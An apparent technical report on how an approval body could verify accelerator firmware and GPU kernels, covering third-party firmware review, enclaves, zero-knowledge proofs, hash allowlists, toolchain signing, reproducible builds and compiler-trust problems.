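The Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares designs for data-centre hardware, runs a review programme that publishes much less. Before the programme began, many data-centre operators hired their own experts to audit device makers' firmware. Microsoft explains that the results usually reassured only the operator that had commissioned them. Microsoft and Google helped set up the Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement programme (S.A.F.E.) in 2023 so that one review could serve every customer. According to the Open Compute Project's *OCP S.A.F.E. Program*, it is intended for GPUs and other accelerators as well as ordinary processors and network controllers.

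Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson (2025), in *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to*, describe the process from the point of view of NCC Group, one of the approved review companies:

1. The vendor hands over design documents and circuit diagrams and makes its engineers available. The reviewer uses these to write or check a threat model, a description of the attacks that the device should withstand.
2. The reviewer examines the firmware at one of three levels. Scope 1 covers flaws in a single component, including a reading of the source code. Scope 2 adds the way components interact, and Scope 3 adds resistance to physical attacks.
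3. The vendor receives a detailed private report, fixes what it chooses to fix and can ask for a retest.
4. If the vendor asks, the reviewer writes a short report for publication in a public repository.

The short report identifies the firmware by version and hash and lists any unresolved issues. The reviewer digitally signs the report (IOActive, *OCP S.A.F.E. Cybersecurity Services*, 2026). A customer can compare the hash with that of the firmware on its own devices without seeing any source code.

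The programme's main limit for an approval body is that it doesn't pass or fail anyone. A short report shows that a review took place and what was left open, so the body would need its own rule, such as refusing any image with a serious open flaw. The vendor also decides whether to publish anything, so it can keep an embarrassing result quiet, although it then can't claim the programme's endorsement. Reviewers have some leverage because they can refuse to write a short report if the vendor has withheld too much information.

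Each new firmware release needs another review, though reviewers concentrate on what has changed. Kondziela and colleagues don't say how many reports the programme has published, so it is hard to judge whether it could handle 300 images a year. In an early review, NCC Group (2023) examined Caliptra, a root-of-trust design, in August and September 2023 and published its full 71-page report as well as the short one. Caliptra's code is open, so the long report gave away few secrets. The public would probably get only the short report on a GPU maker's private firmware.

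### Limiting what the reviewer sees

The Huawei centre and S.A.F.E. both rely on trusted people reading secret source code. Other methods reveal less of the code to the reviewer, but they are less mature or prove less.

| Method | What the reviewer learns | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Review on the vendor's premises | Everything, but takes no copies away | In use |
| Binary-only review | The machine code | In use for firmware, research tools for kernels |
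| Analysis in a trusted execution environment | A verdict and a hash | Parts exist, little deployment on accelerators |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A verdict and a hash | Research |
| Delayed disclosure | A hash now, the source later | Simple to set up, but too late to prevent harm |

Reviewing code on the vendor's premises stops reviewers from copying it, but a kernel specialist will still remember a clever optimisation. A laboratory would therefore probably want reviewers to promise not to work for a rival for a year or two.

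Reviewing only the binary keeps the programmer's comments, names and templates private and avoids the problem of matching source code to the binary. How much the review discloses depends on who already has the binary. A vendor that ships unencrypted firmware to thousands of customers discloses almost nothing new by sending it to a reviewer. A laboratory that runs a kernel only in its own data centres would be disclosing a binary that outsiders don't have, and translation tools such as CuLifter make it easier to recover the method from it.

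#### Analysis inside a trusted execution environment

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a protected area of a processor whose contents the machine's owner can't read or change. It can hold both the secret kernel and the program that checks it:

1. The laboratory and the approval body agree on an analysis program, and both inspect it.
2. The enclave loads the program and produces an attestation, which contains the program's hash and a public encryption key.
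3. The laboratory checks the attestation, then encrypts its kernel with that key and sends it in.
4. The enclave analyses the kernel and signs a short result, such as "accepted", together with the kernel's salted hash.
5. The approval body verifies the result and approves that hash.

The laboratory must ensure that the result carries no other information. A dishonest analysis program could leak part of the kernel through the time it takes to answer, or through the random numbers that some signature schemes use. Fixed answer times and a signature scheme that allows only one valid signature per message would close these two channels.

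Petrie and Aarne warn that auditors may find it harder to verify firmware on a proprietary chip than code on a dedicated guarantee processor. The same concern applies to enclaves.

Most of the tools that check kernels without running them could run in an enclave on an ordinary processor. Honeycomb already relies on AMD's protected virtual machines, and its timings are probably the closest guide to how long such checks would take. It needs 30 milliseconds per kernel, so even with a tenfold slowdown, one machine could check a day's 2,000 binaries in about 10 minutes. SentryWard takes a median of 14.9 seconds per kernel, or about eight hours for 2,000 kernels before any slowdown. RESOLVE takes nearly two and a half hours per kernel, so it would need about 200 copies running around the clock. Tools that use a language model, such as KernelArmor, would need the model inside the enclave too, because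 sending the source to an outside service would disclose it.

Tests that run the kernel need an enclave that includes the accelerator. Wang, Huang and colleagues surveyed 51 designs for such enclaves in *SoK* and concluded that they were not yet widely used. Most suit only one type of accelerator, only 12 have public source code, and most lack features needed for reliable attestation. A GPU enclave also depends on the GPU's firmware, which Hasan (2025) identifies in *FAARM* as the weak point on Arm's Mali chips. An approval body therefore shouldn't use a GPU enclave to judge that GPU's firmware.

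#### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing why. Here the statement would be "I know a binary that matches this hash, and the agreed analysis program accepts it." The laboratory runs the analysis on its own machines, records every step and generates the proof from that record. Anyone can check the proof, usually in seconds or less, and the admission check allows only a binary that matches the hash to load.

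The laboratory never sends its code anywhere, and nobody has to trust a chip maker's enclave. The second advantage would matter in a treaty between rival states, because a state that distrusts American processors would have little reason to believe an attestation from one.

The drawback is that producing a proof with a general-purpose system often takes tens of thousands of times as long as the computation itself, and sometimes far longer. If the factor were 100,000, proving a 30-millisecond Honeycomb check would take 50 minutes, and a day's 2,000 binaries would keep about 70 machines busy around the clock. Proving a 15-second SentryWard check would take more than two weeks for one kernel. These are rough estimates, and a proof system designed for one analysis could be much faster.

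The proof must also cover the hash. A FlashAttention kernel of 110,000 instructions, at 16 bytes each, takes up about 1.8 megabytes. SHA-256 processes a file in 64-byte blocks, about 27,500 for this kernel, and each block adds tens of thousands of arithmetic steps to the proof. Some newer hash functions take far less computation to prove, but the admission check would have to support one of them.

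#### Delayed disclosure

A laboratory could also submit a salted hash of its source now and promise to reveal the source after, say, a year, when rivals have probably caught up. It can't swap in cleaner source later, because the hash wouldn't match. Hashing takes almost no computing, but the approval body still has to rebuild and read the source when it arrives.

In the worked example, about 500,000 binaries would run before anyone read the source of any of them. If reviewers then examined a random 1%, they would read 20 per working day. They would have about a 63% chance of catching a laboratory that had hidden something in 100 kernels, but only a 1% chance if it had used just one. They could sample a larger share of the kernels that handled weights or ran unusually often. Discovery after a year may deter a company that fears a penalty, but it can't bring back stolen weights or undo a forbidden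 training run.

### Two cases

The first case is a vendor's management firmware, which monitors an accelerator board's power and temperature and lets an operator restart the board remotely. The vendor ships the compiled file to every customer, so that file isn't much of a secret, but the source code is. A flaw in the firmware could give an attacker control of the board. The firmware does many different things, and no single property that a tool could prove would cover them all.

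Human review on the vendor's premises suits this case, with a short signed report in the style of S.A.F.E. The reviewer should rebuild the binary there and compute the hash, and the vendor should have to give the approval body the result even if the result is never published. If two rival states need assurance, each could accredit its own review company to repeat the work in the same building, and the hashes should match. The public entry should wait until the update is available, to avoid warning attackers of an unfixed flaw.

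The work looks manageable if reviewing an update takes much less work than a first review. The 300 images a year came from four releases for each of 75 combinations of component and chip generation. If a first review took one person-year, as at HCSEC, and an update took a tenth of that, the first year would need about 98 reviewers and later years about 30.

A laboratory's new attention kernel is a harder case. If the laboratory is only defending its own weights, it can review the kernel internally and tell nobody. If an outside body must approve it, the best choice today is probably an enclave on an ordinary processor that runs a memory check on the binary and releases only the verdict and a salted hash. Zero-knowledge proofs could replace the enclave if the computation they require falls far enough.

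The memory check wouldn't show that the kernel computes attention. For a standard form of attention, the enclave could compare the kernel with a reference operation that the laboratory secretly selects from a library held in the enclave. A newly invented form wouldn't be in the library, so the laboratory would have to supply its own reference, and someone would have to read it to know what the kernel does. A reference can be short and simple, so reading it wouldn't expose the optimisations, but it would expose the new design, which may be the more valuable secret.

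The approval body could let such a kernel run based on the memory check, accepting some risk of hidden behaviour. The source would stay sealed for a year, but if other monitoring raised suspicion, it would be inspected earlier on the laboratory's premises. The kernel could still leak weights through the last digits of its output, but the laboratory would be the main victim, so its own staff have a strong reason to check the source for such leaks.

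## Approving each binary by its hash

Once a reviewer accepts a kernel or firmware image, the approval has to reach every accelerator that may run it. The most direct way is a hash allowlist, a signed list of the hashes of approved binaries. Accelerators refuse to run any binary whose hash isn't on the list, so each approval covers only the exact file the reviewer examined.

### From a reviewed binary to a signed list

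The procedure has five steps:

1. Each signer computes the SHA-256 hash of the binary that the reviewer examined.
2. The approval body adds the hash to its list and gives the list a new version number.
3. The signers sign the whole list. Under a three-of-five rule, a day's 2,000 new kernels would then need three signatures instead of 6,000.
4. The approval body sends the list to the accelerators through their hosts. A dishonest host can't add an entry, because the signatures would no longer match.
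5. When the host sends a binary, the accelerator computes its hash, looks for it on the list and loads the binary only if it finds a match.

In the last step, the accelerator has to hash the copy it will run, in memory that the host can't change afterwards. Otherwise the host could submit an approved kernel for checking and swap in a different one before launch. NIST's *Guide to Application Whitelisting* (Sedgewick, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2015) warns that most allowlisting tools for ordinary computers check files in storage but don't ensure that the copies in memory stay the same.

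The lookup can be fast. *HADES-IoT* (2019) describes an allowlist for small internet-connected devices that intercepts every request to start a program and looks up the program's SHA-256 hash in a hash table, so the delay doesn't grow with the list. Each hash also covers the program's location on the device, and sometimes other details, so the same file can be approved in one location but not another. An accelerator's list could similarly attach conditions to a kernel, such as the limits on its arguments that Honeycomb checks at launch.

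### Version numbers and Merkle trees

If the approval body removes a flawed kernel from the list, an owner who wants to keep using the kernel could give the accelerator an older list, which still has valid signatures. To prevent this, the accelerator stores the highest version number it has accepted and refuses any list with a lower one.

Rollback protection for firmware works the same way, but allowlists change much more often. Some chips record firmware versions by burning one-time fuses. If each daily list used one fuse, a chip with 128 fuses would run out in a little over four months, so it would need rewritable protected memory instead. Version numbers also don't help if the owner never delivers the new list. Each list could have an expiry date, but then the accelerator would need a clock that the owner can't turn back.

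The small protected processor that makes the check may not have room for the whole list. A Merkle tree lets the processor store a single hash instead. For a list of four kernels, A, B, C and D, the approval body hashes each kernel, then hashes the results for A and B together, and those for C and D together. It then hashes these two results together to get the root hash, which it signs.

To load kernel C, the host sends it with the hash of D and the combined hash of A and B. The accelerator hashes C, combines the result with the hash of D, combines that with the combined hash of A and B, and compares the outcome with the signed root. To load an unapproved kernel, a host would have to find other hashes that lead to the same root, which is not feasible.

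Doubling the list adds only one hash to this proof. For 60,000 kernels, the host sends 16 hashes, or 512 bytes. The root changes with every new list, so the host has to update its proofs, which takes an ordinary processor well under a second.

The approval body could also sign each hash separately instead of using a list. An approval would then take effect as soon as the laboratory received the signature, but the signature would remain valid until the accelerators received a revocation notice.

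| Method | What the accelerator stores | What comes with each kernel | How the approval body drops a kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full list | 1.92 MB for 60,000 kernels | Nothing | Issues a new list |
| Merkle tree | 32 bytes | 512 bytes | Issues a new root |
| Separate signatures | The signers' public keys | 64 bytes per signature, for a common type | Needs a second list, of withdrawn hashes |

A Merkle tree also helps with secrecy, because the approval body could publish only the root and give each laboratory the proofs for its own kernels. Each proof contains the hash of one other kernel, possibly a rival's, so the body should still salt the hashes.

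### Storage is not the limit

At 32 bytes per hash, the 60,000 approved kernels in the worked example take up 1.92 MB. The 500,000 kernels added each year take up another 16 MB. Even if the approval body never removed a kernel, after ten years the list would fill about 0.2% of the 80 GB of memory on an Nvidia H100. Attaching 30 argument limits of 16 bytes each to every approved kernel would raise the 1.92 MB to about 31 MB.

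Distributing the list is easy too, because a day's 2,000 additions total 64 kilobytes. At an assumed 500 MB per second, the accelerator would hash one of the large FlashAttention kernels in less than four milliseconds.

Review takes far more effort. At one minute per kernel, reviewing 2,000 new kernels a day would take more than four full-time reviewers. At an hour each, it would take 250. Automated checks can do most of this work, but every binary still needs its own decision, because an accelerator won't run even a harmless kernel if its hash hasn't been approved.

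### Nvidia's allowlist for a vision accelerator

Nvidia supports a list of this kind on one of its smaller accelerators, the Programmable Vision Accelerator (PVA). The PVA processes images on the company's Jetson boards, small computers for robots and similar machines, and on its DRIVE systems for cars. The PVA driver can check each program against an allowlist and refuse any that isn't on it, according to Nvidia's *VPU Application Signing*.

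A script in Nvidia's development kit creates the list by reading the compiled programs and adding an entry for each. The kit's build system runs the script automatically. Nvidia calls the entries cryptographic signatures, but its instructions don't mention a secret key, so the entries seem to work more like hashes.

Each software package can come with its own list. An administrator copies the lists into one directory, and a tool merges them into a single list for the whole system. When someone uninstalls a package, its list should be removed too. Software that runs in a container, a packaged environment with its own files, can come with lists that apply only while the container is running.

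A program may run if it appears on any of the merged lists, so anyone who can write to that directory can approve a program. An approval body could likewise let vendors and laboratories draw up lists, but it would have to merge them itself before signing.

Since version 2007 of the driver, checking has been off at boot until someone turns it on. NVIDIA reversed the default for Jetson boards too. The check was on by default in an older edition of its instructions, *PVA Authentication*, but it is off in the edition for the AGX Orin and AGX Thor boards. NVIDIA doesn't explain the change, but both editions warn that an incorrectly registered program can cause errors and tell users how to switch off the check, so such errors may have been part of the reason.

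On a Jetson board, the administrator can add or remove a list with two commands and disable the check with one. This is reasonable for owners who want to keep unwanted code off their own machines, but a rule that binds the owner could not allow the owner to do either. The accelerator would have to accept only lists signed by the approval body and give the owner no way to disable the check. The check would also have to be in the accelerator's hardware or firmware, because an owner who controls the host can replace the driver.

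Some of Nvidia's car systems come a little closer. On production systems with the safety version of the QNX operating system, developers have to build the list into the system image and reinstall the whole image to change it. But whoever builds the image still chooses the list.

### When the hash changes but the logic doesn't

An accelerator may not load a rebuilt version of an approved kernel even if the source code is the same, because a new compiler or build option can change the binary's hash.

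A compiler update can change the hash of every kernel at once. If a laboratory recompiled all 60,000 approved kernels, it would submit as many binaries as the approval body normally handles in 30 working days. The old and new versions would both have to stay on the list during the changeover.

Updates to ordinary software cause similar bursts. *SLEUTH* (2018), a paper about reconstructing attacks from system logs, collected data from four Ubuntu Linux servers over three to five days. In that time, four security updates and an upgrade of 110 packages changed several thousand program and script files. The researchers wrote one rule instead of listing each file. The rule trusted Ubuntu's package manager, which had already verified the hash of every package it downloaded.

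An approval body that had already reviewed the source and could reproduce the new binary from it wouldn't need to read the source again. It would still have to trust the new compiler or repeat the automated checks on the binary. At Honeycomb's speed, repeating the checks for all 60,000 binaries would take about half an hour. Laboratories could also reduce the work by keeping the same compiler for longer, but they would miss the bug fixes and any speed gains in newer versions.

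Another option is to hash only the machine instructions and the settings that affect how they run, leaving out names, dates and debugging information. The accelerator would then accept binaries that differ from an approved one only in that information, but this wouldn't help when a compiler chose different instructions. The accelerator would also have to interpret the file's format before hashing it, and a mistake there could let an attacker hide code in a part that the check skips.

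### What happened on ordinary computers

Companies have used allowlists on staff computers and servers for years, and their experience is the best available guide to what can break. Sedgewick and colleagues explain that a patched program has a new hash, so updated software may stop working if nobody adds that hash to the list. If nobody removes the old hashes, versions with known flaws can still run.

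Sedgewick and colleagues consider hashes combined with publishers' signatures the most accurate way to identify programs in general, but warn that maintaining an allowlist this way can be a lot of work. They advise organisations to assign dedicated staff and to begin in audit mode, which records unlisted programs without blocking them. Slides from the University of Utah (2019) similarly tell administrators to track carefully what an allowlist will block. Most allowlisting products let an administrator name trusted updaters, whose files join the list automatically, so that the list keeps up with patches.

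Google has one of the best-known large deployments. Its Santa tool can block every unknown program on a Mac. Suh and Saltonstall (2021) say in *Peer reviewed 'allow' and 'deny' software installation decisions to enable scalable protection* that, at Google's size, it is close to impossible for central staff to approve software and still give employees much freedom over what they install.

Google instead let employees vote on which programs to allow. When Santa blocked a program, the user could see malware scan results and vote to allow the program. Enough votes allowed it on the voters' machines, and many more votes allowed it for everyone. If someone flagged the program as malware, voting stopped until an administrator had reviewed it. Administrators could also approve a publisher's certificate, which allowed all software signed with it.

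Voting would be a poor way to approve kernels, because the voters would all work for the laboratory that the rule is meant to restrict. Voting also works only for programs that many people want, and a research kernel may have only one user.

In their 2024 talk *Santa Past, Present, And Future*, Markowsky and White, who both led work on Santa at Google, report that most of Google's staff computers block unknown software by default, but that maintaining allowlists is "not feasible at scale". They illustrate the difficulty with a program whose file hash changes with each version, while the identifier Apple gives its developer stays the same. North Pole Security, which now develops Santa, says that with rules based on a file's hash, any modification "breaks the match".

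North Pole Security also claims that Google ran this approach on more than 100,000 Macs for over a decade without disrupting developers' work. The company sells a product built on Santa, and Google's own account is less favorable. Suh and Saltonstall acknowledge that blocking unknown programs can be onerous for people who build and run new ones. Google let such users apply for an exemption, after which Santa blocked only programs on a list of forbidden software. It also let administrators "bless" a compiler, so that any program the compiler built could run on the machine where it was built. These developers are the closest match for people who write kernels, and Google stopped requiring them to get approval for each file.

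Neither NIST's guide nor Google's accounts report how many legitimate programs the tools blocked or how many support requests followed. A small study, *CodeShield* (2012), gives some idea of how often people need something that isn't on the list. Gates and colleagues had 38 people use an allowlist on their own Windows laptops for six weeks. The list automatically included programs with trusted signatures or installers. To run anything else, the user had to switch to an installation mode, which added whatever ran to the list.

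*Malware Defense*, a set of Purdue University lecture slides, reports that where switching was easy, the median user switched 17 times, and 13 of those switches were useful. Where switching required a reboot, the median was 3.5 switches, all useful. Three months after the study, only seven of the 38 participants were still using the tool, five of them with the version that required a reboot.

Thirteen useful switches in six weeks is just over two a week. If 1,000 researchers at a laboratory each met an unapproved kernel that often, they would make about 2,200 requests a week, or about 580 at the reboot group's rate. Kernel developers would probably need far more approvals, because their job is to write new programs, whereas most people only install them.

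A much larger study, *Large-Scale Identification of Malicious Singleton Files*, shows how many legitimate programs a central list could not anticipate. Li, Roundy and colleagues examined records of billions of program files from 100 million computers over a year. They found that 94% of the files appeared on only one machine, and that among these files, harmless ones outnumbered malicious ones by 80 to 1.

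The largest source of these harmless one-off files was Microsoft's .NET system. Developers distribute .NET programs in an intermediate language, and each computer compiles them for its own processor, usually producing a unique file. Something very similar happens when Nvidia's driver compiles PTX or torch.compile generates a fused kernel. Some other programs were unique because they contained a licence key.

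The one-off files were concentrated on certain computers. More than 94% of computers had fewer than 100 of them, and Li and colleagues found that software development tools such as Visual Studio were a strong sign that a computer had some. Tightly controlled, special-purpose computers were much less likely to have any. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) makes the same distinction, arguing that allowlists are more secure than lists of forbidden programs but have been impossible to maintain on general-purpose computers because so much of their activity is legitimate.

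### Where a hash allowlist fits

Firmware suits this method well because an approval body would add about 300 hashes a year, and each could cover thousands of identical devices. The vendor already signs its firmware, so the list adds a second decision about which of the vendor's releases may run. The list can therefore block old versions with known flaws, which Sedgewick and colleagues point out remain acceptable when a system trusts publishers alone.

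A missing firmware approval also does less damage than a missing kernel approval. The accelerator can usually keep running its current version until the new one is approved, unless the update fixes an urgent flaw. The main problem would be replacement parts that arrive with newer, unapproved firmware and fail to start. Vendors could avoid this by getting the firmware approved before they ship the parts.

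Approval by hash also suits stable libraries reasonably well, especially if the approval body lists whole cubins instead of individual kernels, which makes the list much shorter. A laboratory that serves a finished model could run it in audit mode for a while, record every binary it loads and submit those for approval. The laboratory would then have to plan its software updates around the approval body's schedule.

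Audit mode can miss a kernel that the software rarely uses. A training run might load one kernel only when it restarts after a crash, or only for an unusually small final batch. If that kernel wasn't on the list, the run could stop after several weeks. With 10,000 accelerators at an assumed $2 an hour each, every hour of waiting would cost $20,000. The laboratory should trigger restarts and odd batch sizes during the trial.

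Approving each binary by its hash is a poor fit for research kernels, even if approval is instant, because each revision has to wait for an updated list. Santa originally checked for new rules about every ten minutes, and Google later cut the delay to seconds by sending updates directly. The AI agent Dr. Kernel spent an average of 24 minutes on each operator, over three rounds of revision. Waiting up to ten minutes for a new list in each round could more than double that time. With one list a day, the same work would take three days.

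Most of those entries would also be useless within the hour, because the agent discards nearly all the kernels it tries. Unless research kernels can run in a research partition, an approval has to cover more than one binary.

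## Signing whatever an approved compiler builds

Toolchain signing moves the approval from each binary to the process that builds it. The approval body examines one compiler and one build service, and accelerators then accept every binary the service signs. A researcher who changes a kernel gets a signed version as soon as the compiler finishes. When the compiler is updated, the body approves the new compiler once instead of approving 60,000 new hashes.

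### How a kernel gets its signature

1. A developer submits source code, or intermediate code such as PTX. The approval body may require someone to have reviewed it first.
2. The build service starts a fresh, isolated environment with no network connection and nothing left over from earlier builds.
3. A fixed version of the compiler, which the service identifies by its hash, runs with declared options.
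4. The service records the hashes of the source, the compiler and the finished binary, along with the options. It signs this record with a key that the build itself can't reach.
5. The accelerator accepts the service's signature in its admission check, because the service's key derives its authority from the root key, and loads the binary.

Holding the compiler fixed requires fixed versions of several programs. NVIDIA's *NVCC* explains that nvcc, the standard CUDA compiler, automatically calls a chain of separate tools. One of them, ptxas, turns PTX into machine code.

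If the approval body requires reviewed source, its reviewers can read a template once and let the service build all 240 variants in the earlier example. This suits libraries, but a researcher or AI agent who writes new logic every few minutes would have to wait for a reviewer each time. Avoiding that wait would require the service to accept unreviewed source, and its signature would then give much less assurance about the code.

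### Build provenance and the SLSA levels

The signed record in step 4, called build provenance, is verifiable information about where, when and how a piece of software was produced. The common standard for it is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an open specification that grew partly out of Google's internal practice. Its Build track defines four levels.

| Level | What it requires | What it prevents |
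|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| L1 | A record of how the software was built, possibly unsigned | Honest mistakes, such as building from the wrong version |
| L2 | A hosted build service that generates and signs the record | Tampering after the build |
| L3 | A hardened service whose builds can't influence one another or reach the signing key | Tampering during the build |

An attack in May 2026 showed why a kernel-signing service would need L3. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) describes how attackers published 84 malicious files under the name of TanStack, a family of open-source JavaScript libraries. They proposed a change to the project, and a badly configured workflow ran their code with the project's permissions. That code put altered files in a cache shared with other builds. When the release build loaded the cache, the altered files read the build's identity token from memory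 and used it to publish the malicious files.

The provenance on the malicious packages was genuine, and it named the right repository and workflow. SANS, a security training organisation, called this the first documented attack of its kind to carry valid L3 provenance. SLSA disputes the level, because the build platform met only L2 and an L3 platform would have blocked the shared cache. But L3 would not have fixed the badly configured workflow, and it doesn't show whether the source itself is malicious. A newer part of the standard, the Source Track, records how a change entered the source and whether anyone reviewed it.

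A signing service for kernels will need a cache for speed, and it should key each entry by a hash of all the build's inputs. It should also sign only after a build has succeeded. Both of the TanStack runs that released malicious packages ended in failure, and nobody had set an alarm for that.

### Google's Binary Authorization for Borg

The largest published example of this approach is Google's Binary Authorization for Borg (BAB). Borg runs jobs on Google's servers, and BAB decides which jobs may start. Lees and Chuvakin (2025) say in *How Google Does It* that Borg launches more than four billion containers a week, or about 6,600 a second.

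Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg* (BAB), last updated in May 2024, explains the check. Each service has a policy that sets what code may run under its identity. When someone submits a job, Borg's controller consults BAB and gives the job its cryptographic credentials only if the job satisfies the policy, even if the person submitting it has permission to run it. By default, the code must come from a set location in Google's source repository, which generally means that an engineer other than the author has reviewed it. The build service must have recorded the code's provenance, and the job's settings go through the same review as the code.

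Google allows several kinds of exception:

- Services without access to sensitive data can have a looser policy, or occasionally none.
- A service with a good enough reason can opt out of blocking. BAB still checks its running jobs at least once a day and alerts the owners to violations.
- In an emergency, a developer can override the check by giving a reason. BAB logs the job with a reference to the code and notifies both the service's owners and the central security team.
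- Some work doesn't suit human review before deployment, and Google's examples include "iterative development of machine learning code". It uses other controls there, which it doesn't describe.

The last exception covers the people most like kernel researchers, so BAB is better evidence for production code than for research. Google also says it often lacks the same review controls over changes that outside developers make to third-party code, which for most laboratories would include Nvidia's libraries.

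The four billion launches show that a check at start-up can keep pace with a very large system, but not how many new binaries Google approves or how often BAB wrongly blocks something. BAB also doesn't have to withstand the company that runs the servers, because Google wants the check to work, as a laboratory protecting its weights would. BAB checks a job when it starts, so it would miss any kernels the job compiles afterwards.

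Lees and Chuvakin recommend starting in audit mode. Google's team found that staying in that mode meant spending more time fixing problems than preventing them, and the team now typically enforces the rules on new projects almost from the start.

### Making the compiler enforce a rule

A valid signature from the build service shows where a binary came from, not how it behaves. The kernel that hid pieces of a model's weights in the last digits of its results would be signed, because the approved compiler would faithfully translate its malicious source.

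The signature can also show that a binary follows a rule, if the compiler applies that rule to everything it builds. The compiler could refuse certain operations, such as jumps to a destination that the kernel computes while running. Or it could insert instructions that keep the kernel within limits, even if its source code is malicious.

On Nvidia chips, the natural place for this is PTX. *Racer* (2026) notes that kernels written in CUDA, Triton and several other languages all compile to PTX before they reach the GPU. One extra compiler step, called a pass, could therefore cover all of them.

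*Guardian* (Pavlidakis, Vasiliadis and colleagues, 2024) uses a pass like this to let different cloud customers' programs safely share a GPU. Each program gets one continuous block of GPU memory. Before every instruction that reads or writes GPU memory, the pass inserts two very fast instructions that force the address into that block.

The trick is easiest to see in decimal. Suppose a program owns addresses 70,000 to 79,999, and its kernel tries to write to 52,345. The first inserted instruction keeps only the last four digits, 2,345. The second puts a 7 in front, so the write lands on 72,345, inside the program's block. An address already in the block, such as 73,210, comes out unchanged. The real pass does the same with binary digits, so each block's size has to be a power of two.

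The inserted instructions take about 8 processor cycles, while fetching data from the GPU's main memory takes 220 to 350. Neural networks in PyTorch and Caffe, an older framework, ran 9% slower on average. Testing each address explicitly and stopping on a violation takes about 80 cycles and added far more overhead overall. With the faster method, however, honest developers get no error message when a kernel uses a bad address, and the kernel overwrites some of its own data.

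The pass also worked on closed libraries, because the CUDA 11.7 versions the team used included PTX alongside the machine code. It found 27,987 kernels in PyTorch alone, with 2.9 million reads and writes. The worked example's 60,000 approvals include none of these kernels.

Like Honeycomb, Guardian isolates programs from each other but doesn't stop a kernel from copying weights into its own program's output. Narrower limits would help only partly and would require more inserted instructions.

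Rewriting accepts more kernels than a validator such as Honeycomb, which proves kernels safe without changing them, but rewriting slows every kernel. A signing compiler could combine the two by proving memory accesses safe where it can and inserting instructions only for the rest.

### Rebuilding as a check on the build service

Under toolchain signing, an intruder who controls the build service can get any binary approved. Reproducible builds are one defence, because an independent party can repeat the build and expose any binary the service altered. SLSA points out that a clean rebuild would have exposed the altered TanStack packages.

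According to *Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation* (2026), rebuilding requires the full set of build tools, a build that always gives the same output, and about as much computing as the original build. Kernels take little computing to rebuild. If one takes three seconds to compile, a single processor core could rebuild a day's 2,000 binaries in 100 minutes.

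Getting the same output every time is harder. HCSEC found compilers at Huawei whose output varied from run to run, and GPU compilers can do the same. *Non-deterministic compilation when anonymous namespaces are used*, a post on Nvidia's developer forum, describes using nvcc to compile the same file twice and getting two different hashes. The file contained a single constant, and the compiler generated a new internal name for it each time.

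Clang, the LLVM project's open-source compiler, has a related problem. When it compiles CUDA or AMD's HIP, it sometimes needs a unique identifier for each source file. According to LLVM's *[clang] 98c2128* (2021), it makes one by default from the file's path and the compiler options, so the same source in a different folder can give a different binary. Developers can set the identifier by hand. In a discussion of a newer version of this feature, LLVM's *[clang] [CUDA][HIP] Support CUID in new driver (PR #122859)* (2025), one developer explained that without an identifier the compiler used the file's inode. The file system assigns this number, so it will usually differ on another machine.

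These faults look fixable, since they concern names rather than arithmetic, but an approval body would have to find and fix all of them. The signature can also make the comparison fail if the service puts it inside the file. The Linux kernel documentation's *Reproducible builds* describes how to avoid this by keeping signatures separate and attaching them in a second step.

PyTorch 2.6.0 rebuilt identically on ordinary PC processors in March 2025, according to Reproducible Builds' *pytorch*, a record of automated tests on packages for the Debian operating system. This is somewhat encouraging, but the result doesn't cover builds containing GPU kernels, and there seem to be no published tests of those.

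When a binary can't be rebuilt exactly, an attested build may be good enough. The build runs inside a trusted execution environment, and the hardware signs a statement of the build's inputs and outputs. In *Kettle*, Arko and Asad (2026) describe such a system from their company, Confidential.ai. A customer can check a binary without rebuilding it by verifying one hardware signature and comparing a few hashes. The build machine's own software is reproducible, so outsiders can confirm which program the hardware attested.

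Source code can stay secret in such a system. *Attestable Audit* (2026) describes a scheme that publishes only hashes of the source and settings and a fingerprint of the result. The build tool must either be open source and reproducible or have publicly available binaries. Nvidia's compiler would meet the second condition because anyone can download it.

This approach requires trusting the makers of the processor. Arko and Asad also exclude invasive physical attacks, such as probing the memory connections, from their threat model because these can defeat the hardware's protection. A laboratory guarding against remote intruders may accept that exclusion, but an approval body trying to constrain the laboratory can't, at least while the build machine is in the laboratory's building.

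### When the compiler itself is compromised

Rebuilding is reliable only if the compiler has not been tampered with. In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, described how to plant a flaw that does not appear in any source code.

The attacker alters a compiler so that it adds a backdoor whenever it compiles the program that checks passwords. Anyone reading the compiler's source would notice this, so the attacker makes a second change, which causes the compiler to insert both changes whenever it compiles a new version of itself. The attacker can then delete both changes from the source, and anyone who builds the clean source with the infected compiler will still get an infected compiler.

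In a toolchain-signing scheme, an infected compiler could add a weight-leaking step to every matrix multiplication kernel, and the service would sign them all. A second party that rebuilt the kernels with the same compiler wouldn't detect the leak, because both sets of binaries would contain it.

David A. Wheeler answered Thompson in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2005). Suppose reviewers have a suspect compiler and what its makers claim is its source code. They then need a second, unrelated compiler:

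1. They compile the suspect compiler's source with the second compiler. The result won't match the suspect binary, because the two compilers choose different instructions, but it should behave as the source describes.
2. They use this result to compile the same source again.
3. They compare the output with the suspect compiler, after checking that the suspect can reproduce itself from its own source.

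If the two files are identical, the suspect binary contains nothing that isn't in its source, unless the second compiler carries the same trap. The second compiler can be slow or have other flaws, as long as it compiles this one program correctly. Wheeler later applied the method to GCC, a large and widely used compiler. The method works only if compilation is deterministic, which is another reason to keep the variable names fixed.

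A GPU compiler runs on the host and produces code for a different chip, so the program that could infect it is the ordinary compiler that built it. Because Clang can compile itself, reviewers could apply Wheeler's method to it and have some confidence in the PTX it produces.

### Closed compilers and hand-written assembly

That confidence extends only as far as PTX, because PTX is normally turned into machine code by ptxas or the equivalent code in Nvidia's driver, and Nvidia doesn't publish the source of either. Outsiders can check that ptxas gives the same output each time, but without the source they can't apply Wheeler's method. Nvidia could apply it privately and publish the result, which would reassure its customers more than it would reassure a rival state.

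Guardian's inserted limits also depend on ptxas, which could drop them or translate them wrongly, whereas Honeycomb reads the finished machine code. AMD's compiler would be easier to review because it is open source all the way down to machine code.

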